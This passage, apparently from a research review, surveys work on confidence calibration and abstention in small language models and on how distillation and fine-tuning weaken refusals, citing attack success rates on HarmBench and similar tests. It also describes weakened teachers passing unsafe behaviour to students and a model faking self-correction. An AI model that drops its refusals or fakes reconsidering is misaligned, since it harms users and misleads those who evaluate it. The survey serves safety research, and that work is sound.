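| SDFT, Qwen3-8B, science | 49.1% → 50.0% | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.387 → 0.599 |
| SDFT, Qwen3-8B, tool use | 67.6% → 70.6% | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.085 → 0.555 |
| SDFT, Olmo-3-7B, science | 45.2% → 44.8% | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.397 → 0.568 |
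| SDFT, Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 67.6% → 72.1% | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.503 → 0.580 |
| SDPO, Qwen3-8B, science | 80.6% → 80.3% | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.571 → 0.669 |
| SDPO, Qwen3-8B, tool use | 66.2% → 70.9% | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.504 → 0.573 |
| SDPO, Olmo-3-7B, science | 63.0% → 64.0% | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.505 → 0.654 |
| SDPO, Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 68.0% → 67.6% | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.494 → 0.562 |

Calibration and ranking improved every time, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. The gains in ranking are more valuable, because rescaling confidence after training, as Shen did, can't provide them. An alternative, reinforcement learning with a penalty for miscalibration, was about as well calibrated on science with Qwen3-8B (an ECE of 0.143), but its accuracy was 65.8 percent, against 74.5 percent without the penalty.

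The remedy can overcorrect. After it, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters was right about 58 percent of the time but stated an average confidence of about 30 percent, which made it underconfident by about 28 points. Zhang and colleagues present this as a model that knows its limits, and it is safer than claiming 100 percent. But a system that passes low-confidence questions to a larger model would pass on many that the small one could have answered.

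The new caution also does not transfer well to other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained models with SDFT and the remedy on one task and tested them on the other, ECE was lower than without the remedy in all four tests, but the models were still overconfident by 31 to 37 points in three of them. In the fourth test, Qwen3-8B on chemistry was underconfident by 11 points, and its ranking was no better than without the remedy. These results suggest that much of what the model learns is how often it succeeds at the kind of task it practiced, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it learns a general skill of judging itself.

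The remedy requires extra computation only during training. SDPO already generates several attempts at each question, so the remedy can reuse them, while SDFT must generate eight more answers per question. After training, the model states its confidence as part of a single answer, which suits a phone better than generating many answers and comparing them.

The need for checkable answers is a bigger limitation, because a request for advice about a difficult colleague has no known answer the way a multiple-choice question does. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without an automatic checker, which counts how often the student's attempts agree with an answer from the teacher. With SDFT on Qwen3-8B, this version did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.271 on science and 0.240 on tool use. However, the teacher still had a correct example in its prompt, so the method still needs good reference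 answers.

A related method needs no privileged teacher and has worked on a small model. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and used the known answers to convert how often the model gave each response into a realistic probability that it was correct. They then fine-tuned the model to add one of five phrases to each answer, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

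For Llama-3.2-3B, this training raised AUROC on MMLU from 0.548, when the researchers simply asked the model for its confidence, to 0.743. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, it rose from 0.545 to 0.784. Ministral-8B improved less, from 0.587 to 0.693 on MMLU and from 0.539 to 0.632 on SocialIQA. The small model therefore had information about which of its answers were right, but did not express it until it was trained to. Llama-3.2-3B also became less accurate, falling from 61.3 to 53.2 percent on MMLU and from 68.5 to 65.3 percent on SocialIQA.

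## Whether small models can tell when they do not know

Even after training by Hager and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B expressed uncertainty alongside its answers instead of declining to answer. Users who ignore confidence labels are protected only if the model abstains when it is likely to be wrong. One possible reason models so often guess instead is that developers grade them in a way that rewards guessing.

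### How tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it guesses and no chance if it abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why made-up answers survive the later stages of training. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose data and methods partly by these scores, so a model can end up guessing even if nobody intended it.

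Some of the errors begin in pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only one by one. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a base model closely matches its training text, its error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in that text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should make up at least 20 percent of its answers about birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but the usual tests give developers little reason to do this.

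Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points and the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

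OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. If a model with o4-mini's knowledge abstained on a random 52 percent of the questions, it would get only about 12 percent right, so the newer model must have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. This shows that better abstention is possible, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of either model, so we can't conclude that a model with 2 billion parameters could do the same.

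In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

### Whether knowing less makes it easier

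OpenAI also argues that small models can avoid made-up answers. A small model that knows no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. OpenAI adds that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

The example is convincing for subjects a model has learned nothing about. It is less helpful for ordinary questions in English, where a small model has learned a little about almost everything and has to distinguish, for instance, a treaty it has learned about from one it hasn't. The point about computation has a similar weakness, since even a perfectly calibrated model may be unable to identify which answers to withhold.

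Public scores show that a small model can at least abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures both knowledge and the recognition of gaps in it. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. In Artificial Analysis' current results, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8 percent. Only two versions of Google's far larger Gemini 4 do better, both at 4 percent.

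Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model on the list, looks incautious by the same measure. It answers 79 percent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 57 percent. It is still a much more useful source, because it usually has the right answer.

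A model can also have a low hallucination rate and poor judgement. Suppose two models both have a rate of 8 percent. If one gets 5 percent of the questions right, it gets 7.6 percent wrong, and most of the answers it gives are false. If the other gets 20 percent right, it gets 6.4 percent wrong, and three quarters of its answers are true. LFM3-1.7B is good evidence that small models don't have to guess at everything, but its rate doesn't show that it abstains on the right questions.

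### Questions that have no answer

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether models abstain on the right questions. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in five pairs of related models, one smaller and one larger. They gave each model 1,000 questions from each of three collections, half of them unanswerable. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions concern unsolved problems or future events. In SQuAD 2.0, they sound plausible, but the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer. In MuSiQue, they require combining several documents, one of which is missing.

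The researchers measured each model's inclination just before it wrote its first token. At that point the model has a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues collected a set *A* of 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient", and put all other tokens in a set *C*. The commit–abstain margin is the difference between the highest logits in the two sets:

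$$\Delta(x) = \max_{k \in C} z_k(x) - \max_{k \in A} z_k(x)$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin is the difference between two logits, so it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases.

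AUROC here is the probability that an answerable question has a higher margin than an unanswerable one. It averaged 0.811, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. The error rates in the table are for the half of the questions set aside for testing. A model that ignored the question would have error rates that add up to 100.

| Model | AUROC | Unanswerable, answered anyway | Answerable, abstained | Sum of the two error rates |
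|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.761 | 38.0% | 30.9% | 68.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.821 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 60.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.750 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 71.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.878 | 27.9% | 18.1% | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.723 | 33.7% | 41.6% | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 22.4% | 47.5% | 69.9 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.818 | 25.2% | 32.0% | 57.2 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.875 | 38.0% | 11.5% | 49.5 |
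| Phi-4-mini 4B | 0.813 | 35.1% | 23.9% | 59.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.859 | 19.5% | 38.3% | 57.8 |

In four of the five families, the larger model answered fewer of the unanswerable questions. The exception is Ministral, where the share rose from 25 to 38 percent. But the larger Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 models also abstained more often on questions that had an answer. Gemma is the only family in which the larger model made fewer errors of both kinds. Phi-4 answered far fewer of the unanswerable questions than Phi-4-mini, but the sum of its two error rates is barely lower, so most of the difference comes from abstaining more readily.

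Size therefore seems to improve the signal somewhat, but the point at which a model declines to answer varies between families for other reasons, probably including their training. The benefit of size also depends on the task. On MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0, noticing that evidence is missing takes careful reading, and the larger model had the higher AUROC in all five pairs on MuSiQue and in four on SQuAD 2.0. On KUQ, which supplies no documents, the larger model scored higher in only three.

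These results don't directly test the argument about Māori. Nobody can answer the unanswerable questions, so a model can recognize many of them without knowing anything about its own limits. Nguyen and colleagues also leave out wrong answers to answerable questions. A model that abstains on a question too hard for it is behaving sensibly, but the test counts that as an error if the documents contain the answer. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 74 percent of the answerable MuSiQue questions, and some of those abstentions may have been sensible.

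### Doubt that doesn't change the answer

A model with an AUROC of 0.75 has some information about which questions it can't answer, but it may still try to answer 40 percent of them. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues looked at the parts of each model that produce the margin. These are attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. Each part adds its output to a running total, so they could estimate how far it pushes the model towards answering or abstaining.

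The researchers added adjustable gates to the most promising parts of each model and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all. If a part's gate resisted the pressure, that part evidently mattered to the decision. Between 2 and 12 percent of a model's parts passed this test.

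The parts that favor answering tend to come in earlier layers. Even on unanswerable questions where the model finally abstains, the margin builds towards answering for about the first 80 percent of the layers before the parts that favor abstention pull it back. When the model wrongly answers, this correction comes too late or is too small. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of control, not knowledge.

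Making the correction stronger doesn't solve the problem, however. Multiplying the output of the abstention parts by up to three reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 30 to 20 percent, but raised needless abstentions from 32 to 42 percent. The two rates added up to 62 percent before and 61 percent after, so the models abstained more often without getting better at telling which questions were answerable.

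An added classifier worked much better. This small neural network uses the contributions of 16 to 64 parts, along with a few summary figures, to estimate whether the question is answerable. It raised the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain from 69.2 to 81.4 percent. Needless abstentions fell from 32 to 13 percent. The accuracy figures imply that wrongly answered questions fell much less, from 30 to about 25 percent, so the main benefit was that the models answered more of the questions they had needlessly declined.

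The five smaller models gained as much from the classifier as the five larger ones. With it, the smaller models averaged 79.0 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for the larger models without it. A developer could therefore gain more by reading a small model's internal signals than by replacing it with a model two to five times its size.

Part of the gain may come from a better threshold. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold on separate questions but left the models' own threshold at zero, which suits some models badly. But AUROC also rose by 0.08 on the test questions, and changing a threshold can't raise AUROC. A classifier that read randomly chosen parts gave almost no improvement. The full method gained about 7 points on two collections it had not trained on, so only some of what it learned carries over to new kinds of question.

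The labels are also open to dispute. One KUQ question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered that data sharing and engagement can. This counted as a failure to abstain, though many doctors would probably give the same answer.

### Teaching doubt to very small models

Attempts to teach doubt to still smaller models have gone badly. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to train models with 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters to check their work, acknowledge uncertainty and accept correction. A chain of larger teacher models wrote the training examples, each adding a different attitude, such as rigor or self-criticism. Sadasivan used 1,085 of these examples to train Qwen3-0.6B.

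Sadasivan had drafted a paper around two early gains before a second check showed that both were false. One was a rise from 14.6 to 29.9 percent on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and the other was a rise of 33.9 points on a measure of appropriate uncertainty.

The trained model's gain in programming came from a limit of 512 tokens per answer. When the limit was doubled to 1,024, the untrained model's score rose by 21 points to 36.0 percent, and the trained model's fell slightly to 28.0 percent. Sadasivan attributes the distortion to the trained model's long reasoning, but these results suggest that the shorter limit had lowered the untrained model's score more.

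The uncertainty gain came from the judge, another language model, which had counted the hedging phrases in the training data as signs of calibration whether or not they were appropriate. When the judge used the same instructions for both models, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the untrained one 12.39. The trained model was also less likely to fix a wrong answer after being told it was wrong (7.5 against 10.5 percent). It had learned to write phrases like "let me reconsider" without learning to reconsider, which Sadasivan calls "self-correction theater".

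Larger students did no better. Qwen3-1.7B's score on a programming test fell from 83.5 to 67.7 percent, but 89 percent of the teachers' responses were essays, not code, so the drop reflects the data more than a weakness of small models. The result for Gemma 4 E2B is more troubling. Sadasivan trained it on questions about French cooking, with examples that gave the correct facts in a uniformly warm and orderly style, and the share of required facts in its answers fell from 45.2 to 37.9 percent.

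Even before training, E2B's tone was not a useful sign of whether an answer was wrong. On 100 cooking questions, it sounded confident in 91.4 percent of its correct answers and 90.5 percent of its wrong ones. A sample this small could hide a difference of about 10 points, but a cook would need a much larger difference to know which answers to check.

Sadasivan also tested for uncertainty that the model's answers did not express, using a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of each answer. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.683. On 193 fresh questions, its AUROC was 0.516, close to chance. The result for SmolLM2-1.7B was 0.519, but that model got only 9 of the fresh questions right, which is too few to learn much from.

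The teachers' hedges reflected the teachers' own uncertainty or style, not the student's errors, so these failures don't show that small models can't learn doubt. Zhang and colleagues and Hager and colleagues based their training targets on the student's own success rate, and both improved the ranking of its answers. Sadasivan did not test such targets and leaves open whether rewards for checkable results would work.

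### Missing knowledge or failure to act

A model that answers when it should abstain may lack usable information about its limits, or it may have that information and not act on it. To tell which, a researcher has to test the model's best available internal signal and its behavior on the same new questions, and compare how well each separates the questions the model can answer from those it can't. If both are near chance, the model probably lacks the information. If the internal signal is clearly better, the model has the information but isn't acting on it.

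By this test, the models of 3 and 4 billion parameters in the study by Nguyen and colleagues mostly fail to act, at least on unanswerable questions. E2B's answers on French cooking look more like missing knowledge. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that useful doubt appears somewhere between 2 and 3 billion parameters. Sadasivan's classifier was trained on 100 examples, and Nguyen and colleagues' on far more. The fresh cooking questions were also harder, since E2B's share of correct answers fell from 58 to 28.5 percent. And it may be easier for a model to detect that a passage lacks an answer than that its own memory is wrong.

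Neither a classifier's failure nor its success is conclusive by itself. It may fail because it was applied to the wrong part of the model, and it may succeed by learning something about the questions that played no part in the model's own uncertainty, for instance that questions about the future have no answer. Testing it on questions about new subjects reduces the risk of a misleading success, as do interventions like the gates.

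Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, examined the harder case of questions that have an answer the model may not know. They used Qwen3-14B, which is much larger than a small model, and a scoring rule equivalent to the one Kalai and colleagues propose. In one approach, they trained the model itself to choose between answering and abstaining. In the other, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of its answers, marked right or wrong, to decide which answers to show.

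Training the model brought no consistent gain, although each run used only 504 questions, while the selector's examples came from 2,000. On TriviaQA, the system answered 20.2 percent of questions when it used a filter based on the model's own confidence, and 23.0 percent of those answers were wrong. With the selector, it answered 30.9 percent, and 14.5 percent of those answers were wrong. The selector thus gave about 11 more right answers per 100 questions with no more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that always abstained. Even at 14 billion parameters, a rule for abstaining that works on one set of questions may not be good enough for another.

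If a small model has a usable signal of when it doesn't know, a developer can help it decide better when to answer by setting a better threshold, adding a selector, or training it on its own mistakes. If the signal is missing, training on more examples of "I don't know" will mostly teach the model to abstain more often, both on questions it could have answered and on those it couldn't. The developer would then do better to give it documents to consult, restrict it to subjects it knows, or send its questions to a larger model.

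## What distillation and compression do to refusal

Developers often distill into a student model that can already refuse harmful requests. The student may lose some of that caution if the training data teach only harmless skills. Adding the teacher's refusals to the data may make the student more cautious, or the student may copy the wording without the judgement. Refusals should in principle be easier to copy than abstentions, but training data with and without refusals have both made students less safe.

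Further training of any sort can weaken refusals, so a rise in attack success rate (ASR) after distillation isn't necessarily the teacher's doing. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs a second copy of the student that trains on the same examples, in the same format and for just as long, but without the teacher. If the student's ASR is *A*<sub>0</sub> at the start, *A*<sub>F</sub> after this ordinary fine-tuning and *A*<sub>D</sub> after distillation, then

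$$A_D - A_0 = (A_F - A_0) + (A_D - A_F)$$

The first bracket is the effect of further training, and the second is what the teacher adds. When the student learns from the teacher's written answers rather than its probabilities, the control copy should train on answers that another source, such as people or the student itself, gave to the same requests. Few studies include such a control.

### Distillation on harmless data

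Budathoki and colleagues trained three student models, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B, each with a teacher of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the same family. The students had already been instruction-tuned and could refuse harmful requests. The training data were about 11,400 harmless instructions, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn.

The researchers trained the students in two formats, the model's own chat template and a plain format without the template's markers. They tested every model in the chat format because that is how people use them.

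Distillation in the chat format raised ASR by at most 8 points on two of the four safety tests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and by more on the other two, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Student and test | As released | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
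| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

Distillation in the chat format raised ASR in every row, by 15 points on average. Llama's ASR rose from 12 to 40 percent on HarmBench, and Gemma's rose from 16 to 51 percent on SORRY-Bench. In the plain format the average rise was 4 points, nearly all of it from Llama on HarmBench.

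In the chat format, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher raised the attack success rate by 12 points on average, about three quarters of the rise after distillation. Gemma did slightly worse without a teacher than with one on SORRY-Bench, as did Qwen on both SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. Distilling from a teacher clearly raised the rate more than ordinary fine-tuning only on HarmBench, by 17 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma.

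Even Llama's 17 points depend on the loss function. The main experiments used forward KL divergence. When Budathoki and colleagues switched to reverse KL, Llama's ASR on HarmBench was 26.6 percent, only 4 points above ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma's on SORRY-Bench was 41.3 percent, 12 points below it. A teacher can therefore either limit or worsen the loss of caution.

Some of the teachers may have lost caution before distillation began, since the paper lists them as fine-tuned. The Llama teacher scored 30.4 on everyday instructions, close to the 30.3 of a copy trained on the harmless data in the chat format and far above the released model's 20.2. That training raised the ASR of Gemma's 9-billion-parameter model on SORRY-Bench from 12 to 46 percent. If the Gemma teacher also had this training, the student's 51 percent may be partly due to learning from a less cautious teacher. The larger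 Gemma's result also means that fine-tuning on harmless data is a danger for larger models as well as small ones.

### Which format does the damage

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main driver of the loss. They tested this by giving teacher and student different formats, again with ASR in percent:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama 3B, HarmBench | Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench |
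|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 29.8 | 19.2 |
| Plain | Chat | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Chat | Plain | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8 | 51.4 |

These numbers don't support the paper's conclusion very well. When only the student used the chat format, ASR rose by 1 or 2 points. It rose much more when the teacher and student both used the chat format, and in one case (Llama on HarmBench) when both used the plain format. Using the same format for both seems to matter more than which format the student uses.

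Gemma reached 53 percent on SORRY-Bench after ordinary fine-tuning in the chat format, but only 18 percent when it learned from a teacher that used the plain format. The teacher's probabilities may have kept the student close to its original behavior, or the mismatch may have preserved its caution by preventing it from learning much. Scores on everyday instructions would help decide between these explanations, but the paper gives only safety scores for the mismatched pairs.

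The plain format has a similar problem. Distillation raised Gemma's score on everyday instructions from 22.4 to 30.2 in the chat format, but only to 23.6 in the plain format. Budathoki and colleagues reject the idea that the plain-format students were safer only because they had learned less, because the plain-format Llama was less useful than the Llama fine-tuned in the chat format, yet had a higher ASR on HarmBench. Their evidence is a single case, the one in which the plain format failed to protect the student.

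They also looked for changes inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and called the difference a "refusal direction". After distillation in the plain format, this direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the original, where 1 means no change. In the chat format, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction shrank by about half in Gemma, 30 percent in Qwen and 9 percent in Llama.

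This suggests that Gemma and Qwen got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than only becoming more likely to comply. The explanation fits Llama less well, because Llama had the largest rise on HarmBench but lost the least separation, and in the plain format its ASR more than doubled with no loss of separation. A direct test of judgement would need an over-refusal rate, which the experiment did not measure.

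### Copying a teacher's refusals

An obvious remedy is to put refusals into the distillation data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this in ten languages. They collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts meant to draw out unsafe content, and trained three students on them. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages missing from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1 percent of the test prompts. The students' rates, again in percent, were as follows:

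| Student | Before | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on a safer model's responses made all three students less safe in this run. Repeated runs confirmed the rise for Gemma, which averaged 19.7 percent, and a smaller one for Qwen. Llama's rise could have been due to chance. Size probably isn't the whole reason for the result of Gemma, the only small model here, because three students of 12 to 14 billion parameters also got worse, by 8.4 points for Llama 2, 6.8 for Gemma 3 and 0.9 for Qwen3.

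The researchers blame o1-mini's subtler responses. Another model judged about a third of o1-mini's responses to be "boundary" cases, which neither refuse outright nor give harmful help. These include careful discussions of controversial history and replies that handle an unsafe role-play without joining in. A student model with poor judgement could learn from such examples to engage with dangerous subjects, but not learn where the teacher stops.

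When the researchers trained new students on only the simple refusals, the two 8-billion-parameter models became safer than they had been at the start. Gemma improved on its first result but was still more than twice as likely to give an unsafe answer as it had been before any training.

This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, but weaker evidence that the students gained judgement, because a model that sees thousands of short refusals may learn to refuse more of everything. The researchers tested no harmless requests that look harmful. They also did not train a copy on the same prompts with answers from another source, so the effect of o1-mini's answers is hard to separate from that of further training. All three students lost 5 to 8 points on a set of school-level math problems after training on the full data, and leaving out the borderline responses recovered little of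 that loss.

ASR can also rise when a model becomes more fluent in a language without becoming more cautious in it, as Qwen did in Swahili. Before training, 87 percent of its Swahili answers were meaningless or irrelevant. After training, that share fell by about 10 points, and the share of unsafe answers rose by about as much. A low ASR in a language that a model barely speaks is therefore not evidence of caution.

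### Copying the reasoning behind a refusal

A student trained only on a teacher's refusals doesn't learn the reasons for them. Deliberative alignment includes the teacher's reasoning in the training data. The teacher receives a request together with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning before it responds. Another model filters out unsafe examples. The student then trains on the request, the reasoning and the response, but not the policy, so it has to learn to recall the rules.

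*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applied this method to six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four of them small, using seven teachers with 1.5 to 70 billion. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer. The gap in safety between teacher and student did not vary consistently with the teacher's size, and it remained after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

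Teacher size mattered more for general ability. A Qwen student with 14 billion parameters lost about half its score on general tests after training on the reasoning of a teacher with 1.5 billion. A weak teacher may therefore produce a student that is safe but much less capable.

Pathmanathan and Huang also had the students answer each harmful request eight times. In a significant fraction of the cases where a student's single answer was unsafe, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The student followed the rule on some attempts and not on others, even though it wrote out safety reasoning in both cases, so it had not simply failed to learn the rule.

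The unsafe answers were more like what the student would have written before the safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang measured this by the KL divergence between the student's token probabilities before and after training, which was lower on average for unsafe answers. They infer that the old behavior persists despite the new reasoning. Consistent with this, picking the one of the eight answers that was least like the old model's cut the attack success rate by 28 to 35 percent on average across three tests. A refusal that depends on chance gives limited protection, because a user can ask again.

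Refusals learned through distillation can also weaken with further fine-tuning. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that SmolLM2-1.7B had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 1.8 percent after learning refusals from a teacher whose own safety training came after pre-training. Further fine-tuning raised the rate to 15.8 percent. For a student that learned off-policy, from text it had not written, the rate rose from 0.3 to 15.5 percent. A developer who tested either model right after distillation would have thought it very safe, even though a customer's later fine-tuning would have removed much of that safety.

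### Weak refusals that pass through harmless data

A student can also pick up a teacher's weaknesses from harmless answers. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested this on the comparison models Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They weakened each teacher's refusals by five different amounts, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and then trained students from the same model family on the answers.

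This experiment has a strong control. Other students trained on answers to the same prompts from the unaltered teachers, and they carried out only 2 percent (Llama) and 6 percent (Qwen) of the harmful requests in the test. Further training on harmless text had therefore done little damage by itself. König and colleagues express the rest as a transfer ratio:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's ASR} - \text{control student's ASR}}{\text{weakened teacher's ASR} - \text{original teacher's ASR}}$$

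The most heavily weakened Qwen teacher had an attack success rate of 92 percent, up from 4 percent. Its student reached 60 percent, from a baseline of 6 percent. The increase was 54 points for the student and 88 for the teacher, so about three fifths (0.61) of the teacher's loss of caution passed to the student.

Qwen students got steadily worse as their teachers did, but Llama students hardly changed until their teachers were severely damaged. When the Llama teacher's ASR was 45 percent, its student's was 5 percent, and when the teacher's was 94 percent, the student's was 25 percent. Each model was tested on only 100 harmful requests, so small differences could be due to chance, but the large ones are much too large for chance to explain.

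It isn't clear how the weakness passed from teacher to student. The harmless answers may have differed visibly, for instance by including fewer warnings, or too slightly for a reader to notice. Earlier work suggests that this kind of transfer may fail when the teacher and student come from different model families. The result therefore applies best to developers who distill their small models from larger ones in the same family, which is common practice.

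*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents. When the agents' calls to other programs were actually carried out, students of an unsafe teacher showed the unsafe trait 20 points more often than students trained on data in the same format without that trait. The researchers had filtered the training data, and the students' scores on general tests stayed close to the original model's. Results varied widely between training runs, so 20 points is a rough figure. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model can also lose caution by training repeatedly on its own harmless output.

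Developers therefore can't rely on filtering alone. They would not have found the problem in these experiments by checking the training data for harmful text, but in König and colleagues' case, where the teacher's weakness was plain, testing the teacher's refusals would have revealed it.

### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

The best-known distilled models are the six that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. They have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples from its much larger reasoning model, R1. R1 was not especially cautious. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that it did about as well as other leading models on most safety tests but much worse on HarmBench, and advises developers to add a separate risk control system.

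Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared the six R1 students with instruction-tuned models of the same size and family on risky questions in Chinese. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter student is a small model. They counted the questions each model refused, answered responsibly by offering positive guidance, or answered harmfully. The arrows go from the instruction-tuned model to the R1 student.

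| Size and family | Refused | Responsible | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Qwen | 59.0% → 59.0% | 49.2% → 47.1% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| 7B, Qwen | 64.2% → 60.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| 8B, Llama | 60.7% → 59.4% | 44.7% → 50.8% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| 14B, Qwen | 63.9% → 59.4% | 63.7% → 50.5% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| 32B, Qwen | 63.7% → 62.9% | 63.3% → 52.7% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| 70B, Llama | 52.5% → 55.1% | 50.3% → 53.8% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

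The paper concludes that distillation made the models less safe, but its results are mixed. On average, refusals fell from 60.7 to 59.4 percent and responsible replies from 55.6 to 50.7 percent, but harmful replies also fell, from 5.6 to 3.1 percent. The small student refused exactly as often as its counterpart and gave fewer than half as many harmful replies. That counterpart is a specialist math model that is poor at conversation, so it was easy to improve on.

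English-language tests are less favorable. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models with at least 3 billion parameters and found that those distilled from R1 were consistently less safe than their counterparts. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), distilled reasoning models scored 20 percent for safety on one set of harmful prompts, while the matching instruction-tuned models scored 80 percent.

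These comparisons share a flaw. DeepSeek built some of the students from base models that had never been instruction-tuned, so those students had no trained refusals to lose. Comparing them with an instruction-tuned model of the same size shows that DeepSeek's training produced less caution than Alibaba's or Meta's did, but not that distillation removed any.

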